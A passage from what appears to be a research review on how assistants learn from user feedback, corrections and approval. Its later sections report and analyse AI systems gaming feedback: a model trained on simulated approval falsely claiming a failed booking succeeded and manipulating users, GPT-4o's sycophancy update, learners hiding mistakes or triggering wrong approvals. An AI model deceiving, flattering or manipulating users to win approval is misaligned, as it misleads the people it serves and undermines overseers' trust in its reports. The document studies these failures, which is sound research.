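| Fixes only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

SDPO barely helped one model and made the other worse. Keeping Fixes and Specs separate seems to matter. When the researchers trained Ministral on both through a single add-on, its score fell from 53.2 to 51.1. The second add-on also needs examples of answers it should leave unchanged. Without them, Ministral's IFEval score after training on real feedback fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

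Feedback from real users produced smaller gains than feedback from simulated users. Training on 15,000 real examples raised Ministral's scores by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. Its win rate against the answers those users had originally received rose by about one point. A language model judged the feedback fully usable in 97% of the simulated tasks but 50% of the real ones, so results with simulated users probably overstate what an assistant would learn in practice.

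The labels also fit ambiguous commands badly. "Dim" doesn't specify which lamp to lower, so lowering either one satisfies the wording. Under SLIFT's definitions, "no, the one nearest me" would therefore be a Spec, an optional refinement, even though it clarifies what this user means by the command.

### Whether feedback tells the model anything new

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the content of users' complaints adds anything, since a capable model might find its own mistakes without the user's help. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. They then trained two older models on the rewrites. The table shows results for the WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench has longer and harder ones.

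| Training answers | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. One possible reason is that WildBench requests already say clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to look for unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Much of the improvement came from having a stronger model write the answers.

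Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, such as a reversed condition in code. They made four versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, for a total of 2,000 faulty answers. Two models then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of help. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error. The two middle rows each use a smaller sample of 400 answers.

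| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini could fix most of the errors on its own, and full feedback removed about two-thirds of its remaining failures. The weaker model gained more at every level.

With 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because a judge model assessed whether each revision had addressed the feedback, which favours a model that was given the feedback. A human annotator's verdicts also agreed only weakly with the judge's.

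Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a reason earlier tests may have undervalued feedback. They took cases where Gemini fixed the problem only with the user's help, and had a stronger model choose between the revisions made with and without that help. The stronger model chose the corrected revision in 55% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases with real feedback. It often chose changes of style over the correction. Models also seem worse at judging the kinds of error they can't fix themselves.

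This weakens but does not overturn the earlier negative result. Liu, Zhang and Choi also relied on model judges, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers, without training a model on the feedback. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but this has not yet been shown.

They also set aside about half of the real feedback because it did not apply to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan. This kind of feedback would be worth keeping for an assistant that is learning what one particular user means.

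### Early guesses that last through a conversation

A wrong interpretation can persist without any training, because a model's earlier answers stay in its input. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting complete requests into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per message.

In one example, a user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour, and a model may answer three hours. When the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the model should start again and get five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

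Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the request came in pieces. The models' best attempts declined much less than their consistency did, and the gap between good and bad attempts at the same request more than doubled. The models often proposed a full solution too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on it even when it was wrong.

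When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they scored about 95% as well as with the original request, so missing information doesn't explain the drop. Repeating all the pieces at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 on four of the tasks, still well below the 90.9 it reached when the pieces came in one message, probably because its earlier answers were still in the conversation.

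Newer models have the same problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop on four of the original tasks, even though they revealed the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2's score fell from above 90% to 48.5%.

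Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them. They add a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. They argue that users leave out information the model needs, but in this test the user has usually supplied every fact by the end. For this reason, *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses the single-message score as the ceiling for its training method. The mediator may help mainly by discarding the assistant's old guesses, since one of the rules it learned was to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

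In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), the model with the best score on complete requests did not have the smallest drop in score, and the size of the drop depended on the task. *ToolTurns* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. That drop may not be due entirely to the conversation, because the judge could not see some of the evidence from earlier in the dialogue.

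The simulated users in Laban's test added facts but never said an answer was wrong. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares clarifications, rejections and changes of mind with equivalent single messages, and finds performance losses that can persist or grow as the dialogue continues. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos and then received clues that contradicted their answers. Fourteen open models repeated the refuted answer 29% to 65% of the time, and four frontier models did so 15% to 29%.

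Models can also abandon correct answers too easily. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), DeepSeek kept only 57% to 69% of its correct answers to answerable questions after the user questioned those answers. Training a model just to change its answer more often would therefore not solve the problem.

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes how a model settles on a single interpretation of an ambiguous request and then uses it to interpret later clarifications. Coding is especially vulnerable to this problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a correction may appear in the transcript while the plan, the choice of files and the half-written program still follow the original mistake. If further corrections no longer change the agent's basic interpretation, it is better to restart from an updated task description. *Clarification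 Is Not Correction* recommends asking before acting on ambiguous requests with serious consequences.

### Corrections that carry over between conversations

Starting a new conversation discards the old guesses, along with the user's corrections unless the assistant stores them. MemPrompt (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) stored them by giving GPT-3 a growing memory of misunderstandings. In the paper's example, a user asks for a word "similar to" another, GPT-3 gives one that sounds similar, and the user explains that they wanted a similar meaning. MemPrompt stores the explanation and adds it to the prompt when a similar question comes up. TeachMe (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) also avoided retraining the model, by storing users' corrections to a question-answering system's false beliefs and retrieving them for related questions.

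A stored correction can prevent later mistakes, but it can also cause them if it leaves out the context. Suppose the user on the sofa says "no, the floor lamp" and the assistant stores the note "dim means the floor lamp". The note is wrong whenever the user sits at the desk, but a search for "dim" would still retrieve it. A better note would also record where the user was, much as Stoyanchev and colleagues saved each correction with the state of the room. After a later correction from the desk, the assistant could then infer that both notes fit "the lamp nearest me".

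Tests in 2026 suggest that memory alone is not enough. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system called Mem0 for the requests that arrived in pieces, its average score rose from 53.6% to 56.5%, compared with 73.9% with the mediator. The facts were already in the conversation, but the model had difficulty using them.

Li and colleagues tested four memory systems on MemoryBench with two models. With both models, all four systems averaged lower across tasks than the same model without memory. Qwen3-8B scored between 43.0 and 47.5 with the memory systems, compared with 49.2 without memory. With keyword search over past conversations, it scored about 49. These averages show that stored experience can lower performance, but they don't show whether the systems retrieved the wrong corrections or applied the right ones too widely.

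A system may also retrieve a true fact but attribute it to the wrong source. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well personal agents use evidence from a user's past as the state of the conversation changes. GPT-5 had a retention score of 94%, compared with 74% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose failures increasingly involved confusion about the source of the evidence. A home assistant could make a similar mistake by applying a guest's correction to the owner, or a remark about the bedroom to the study.

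One advantage of an explicit note over training is that the user can read and delete it. But if the assistant also keeps the old conversation, it may recreate the note when it next reviews its records, so it would have to mark the original correction as withdrawn too. A lesson in the model's weights has no single entry to remove, so the user would have to train it away with new feedback, as the simulated user did after changing preferences.

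## When the user's feedback is itself mistaken

Suppose a user watching a film on the sofa says "dim", meaning the floor lamp just behind their shoulder. The assistant instead lowers the desk lamp, which lights the wall they are facing. The user sees the wall grow darker, believes the floor lamp has gone down, and says "thanks", praising the assistant for an action based on a misunderstanding.

The trainer's error rate ε and the Edinburgh agents' imperfect teacher both allow for occasional slips, but this user's "thanks" was the right response given what they believed. They will probably say it again during the next film.

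### Feedback as a target or as evidence

Mistaken thanks are a problem only if the assistant's purpose is something other than collecting thanks. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) suggests finding out what a designer really wants by asking how they would react if the learner used certain tricks to get better feedback. If a teacher praises more than they criticise and stops responding once the learner has finished learning, the learner could get more reward by learning slowly. If the teacher mostly criticises, the learner could do better by making the lessons so unpleasant that the teacher gives up. It could also hide its mistakes. A designer who considers these tricks failures wanted a learner that does what the teacher wants, and has probably made a wrong assumption about what praise means.

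If a learner treats feedback as evidence, a harsh teacher simply gives it a lot of information about what not to do. But mistaken praise can still mislead it. Suppose the learner gives "desk lamp" a probability of 0.8 as the meaning of a command, and assumes that the user responds correctly nine times out of ten. A single mistaken "thanks" then raises that probability to 0.97.

### Every learner assumes something about feedback

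Rohin Shah, the guest on Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, has argued in a series of essays on value learning that this kind of assumption is unavoidable. A system can learn nothing from a reward, a demonstration or a correction until it has some rule for what such signals mean. Even the self-calibrating system of Grizou and colleagues, which worked out which signals meant "correct", had to assume that the user was consistent.

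Shah's example is a program that learns to race a boat. Its designer tells it to maximise its score, and on the training course a high score also wins the race. A literal learner concludes that the goal is a high score. A more careful one assumes only that the designer chose an instruction that worked on that course, so it treats "maximise the score" and "win the race" as about equally likely goals. On a new course where the two conflict, it can ask, or choose an action acceptable under both. An assistant that learned "dim" when the user was at the desk faces the same choice when the user moves to the sofa.

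The usual assumption is that people choose better options with higher probability, which treats all human biases as noise. An assistant that takes every "thanks" at face value therefore becomes more confident in a wrong conclusion with every film. Shah thinks an imperfect assumption about people might still be enough to learn some of their values from behaviour, although others conclude that machines can never do this because every such assumption is wrong in some cases. People can also learn to give feedback in the way a system expects.

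### Predicting feedback and finding out what it meant

Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, explains why a learner that predicts feedback very well can still fail to learn what people meant. If people teach a system a concept by showing it examples, the explanation that fits best is "the things the humans would give as examples", which includes their mistakes. Steiner says that in inverse reinforcement learning, the system tries to copy whatever generated its training data, while in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it assumes that the data came from someone who knows the true goal and tries to find that goal.

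An assistant playing the first game might consider a third meaning for "dim": "make it look to the user as if the nearest lamp has gone down". This meaning fits the evenings at the desk, the evenings on the sofa when the user is paying attention, and the films. The true meaning, "lower the lamp nearest me", fits all of these except the films. After five films in which the assistant lowered the desk lamp and the user thanked it, a Bayesian learner would favour the third meaning over the true one by 59,049 to 1, so it would misunderstand the command even though it predicted the thanks correctly.

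Steiner presents the idea while recounting his own failed attempts. To play the second game, the system must identify the human as the other player, which itself requires working out what something refers to. If it instead identifies the process that produces the thanks as the other player, it is back in the first game. Steiner also doubts that the human always intends a single thing.

### Learning how to interpret feedback

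An assistant that cannot be sure what "thanks" means has to learn that too, partly from more feedback. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) addresses this problem, with language as its main example. Nearly everyone learns a language even though no single source defines correct usage, since speakers make mistakes, grammar rules have exceptions, and a native speaker can misjudge a sentence.

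Demski wants a learner to treat each piece of feedback as evidence that later evidence can outweigh. This handles slips, but systematic mistakes also require the learner to reinterpret old feedback. A system might discover that a person's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". The assistant in the study might discover that the user's thanks during a film depend little on which lamp it lowered. The user could also tell it, "don't take my thanks seriously when I'm watching something". But this feedback about feedback may also be wrong, since the user might watch the lamps closely during a dull film.

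This seems to lead to an endless regress. The assistant needs a rule for interpreting thanks, another for learning that rule, and so on, and each rule can be wrong. Demski responds by using one learner for all the levels, so that a lesson from one also applies to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations helps at nearly every level. In the study, learning that the user overlooks things behind them would help the assistant interpret both their thanks and their remarks about their thanks. Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, adds that people can give explicit feedback on only so many levels, so without this sharing the higher levels would remain very uncertain.

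The reply explains what such a learner would need, but nobody has shown that one can be built. Demski's first design accepts feedback at many levels but permanently fixes the meaning of each piece when it arrives, which *Learning Normativity* calls "a big failing". One commenter proposed that the system start by assuming someone is trying to communicate, much as SHRDLURN's pragmatic listener does. Demski objected that this would build in a particular model of communication that the system might never get beyond. It is also unclear how much people could contribute at the higher levels, where they often miss points that would be obvious in a concrete case. An assistant with a roughly correct idea of what it means to be helpful may not need feedback at those levels.

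### Modelling what the user believes

A more direct remedy for the film problem is to model what the user thinks the assistant did. Suppose a robot's hand stops in front of a ball, and the user approves because the robot seems to have grasped it. A learner that takes this mistaken belief into account can conclude that the user values grasping the ball, even though the robot never grasped it.

The same reasoning changes what the assistant should learn from "thanks". The table uses a starting probability of 0.2 for "nearest lamp" and the same assumption that the user responds correctly nine times out of ten to what they believe happened.

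| Chance that the user mistook the desk lamp for the floor lamp | Probability of "nearest lamp" after "thanks" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

If the assistant is sure that the user was mistaken, the praise is evidence against the action it took. If it thinks a mistake was as likely as not, it learns nothing from the praise.

In richer situations, nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events. It is more realistic to suppose that people think in terms of features, such as "the floor lamp is darker". In a simple version, the user's feedback is

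feedback = Σ bᵢ · wᵢ

where bᵢ is how strongly the user believes that feature i is present and wᵢ is how much they value it. The learner estimates the values w from the feedback and the beliefs, then chooses actions by the features they will really produce.

This can still leave the values ambiguous. Suppose lowering the floor lamp is worth 1 to the user and lowering the desk lamp is worth 0. If the user notices only that the room is darker and thinks either lamp equally likely to be responsible, their feedback is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5. Values of 0 and 1, or of 0.5 each, would give the same feedback, however often this happens. If the user once sees the floor lamp go down and gives feedback of 1, the learner can work out both values. In general, the learner cannot distinguish two sets of values that predict the same feedback under every belief the user ever holds.

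The assistant's model of the user's beliefs can be wrong too. An assistant that wrongly thinks the user was mistaken will take sincere praise to mean the opposite, as in the last row of the table. It is often simpler to correct the user's belief, for example by saying "I've lowered the desk lamp", though an assistant whose only goal is to be thanked has a reason to keep quiet.

### What training on approval has taught language models

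Experiments had shown the effect of this incentive before it became a public problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to respond badly when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

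The researchers chose situations where they expected manipulation, so the results do not show how often it would occur in ordinary use. The manipulative models often scored little worse than before on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, so such tests can miss the problem.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in the company's automatic tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release, completed it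 on 25 April, and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for answers it described as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the later account, OpenAI acknowledges that it was responsible for deciding how "to interpret that feedback correctly". That account does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI released several changes together and users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

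Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often. The training they analyse gives each answer a weight of exp(β · reward), where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. The probability of agreeing then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original probability of agreeing, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average weight of all answers. If p is 0.2, m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1, the model's probability of agreeing with the mistake rises from 20% to about 27%. If the model almost never agreed to begin with, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the training has little effect.

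Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions that included such a mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement with the mistake more common on these questions and less common on the others. Training on approval can therefore make a model more truthful where raters favour the truth.

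More ratings would not remove the bias, because the theory already assumes unlimited data. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. In a home, the person who gives the command is nearly always the one who judges the result.

### Which errors average out

Simple reward learning has a good defence when users' errors are random. If a user gives the wrong response with probability ε, whatever the assistant did, an action that deserves praise with probability r receives it with probability

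ε + (1 − 2ε)r

As long as ε is below one half, the better meaning still gets more praise than the other, but by a smaller margin, so the assistant takes longer to learn it.

Suppose again that the user spends one evening in ten on the sofa. The table compares random errors on any evening with errors that depend on what the user can see. In the last row, the user on the sofa often doesn't notice when the assistant lowers the floor lamp behind them. They praise this correct action 60% of the time and the wrong one, lowering the desk lamp, 80% of the time.

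| User's errors | Praise for "nearest lamp" | Praise for "desk lamp" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Random, on 10% of evenings | 90% | 82% |
| Caused by what is visible from the sofa | 96% | 98% |

The user in the last row makes fewer mistakes, on 4% of evenings if the assistant uses the right meaning and 8% if it uses the wrong one. Yet only this user teaches the assistant the wrong meaning. Williams and colleagues also found that rare errors in feedback can still do harm. Only 2% of their simulated users rewarded harmful advice, but the model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave the advice mainly to them.

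Research on automatic checkers, which score a model's answers during training, supports the same distinction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random errors mostly delay learning, although they can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger do limited or gradual damage. Wrong approvals that the model can learn to trigger are the dangerous errors, because they can halt its progress or make its performance collapse. An assistant can trigger wrong approvals from a user in the same way if it can choose which lamp the user sees go down.

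A more elaborate model of the user can also do harm. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that if a robot may be wrong about whether a person is deliberately teaching it or just acting, interpreting the person literally is safer. Their result concerns deliberate teaching, so it doesn't justify taking thanks at face value when the user could not see the lamp. But if the user can see both lamps and errs only at random, a simple learner should get "dim" right after enough evenings of feedback, and a detailed model of the user's beliefs would mostly add another source of error.
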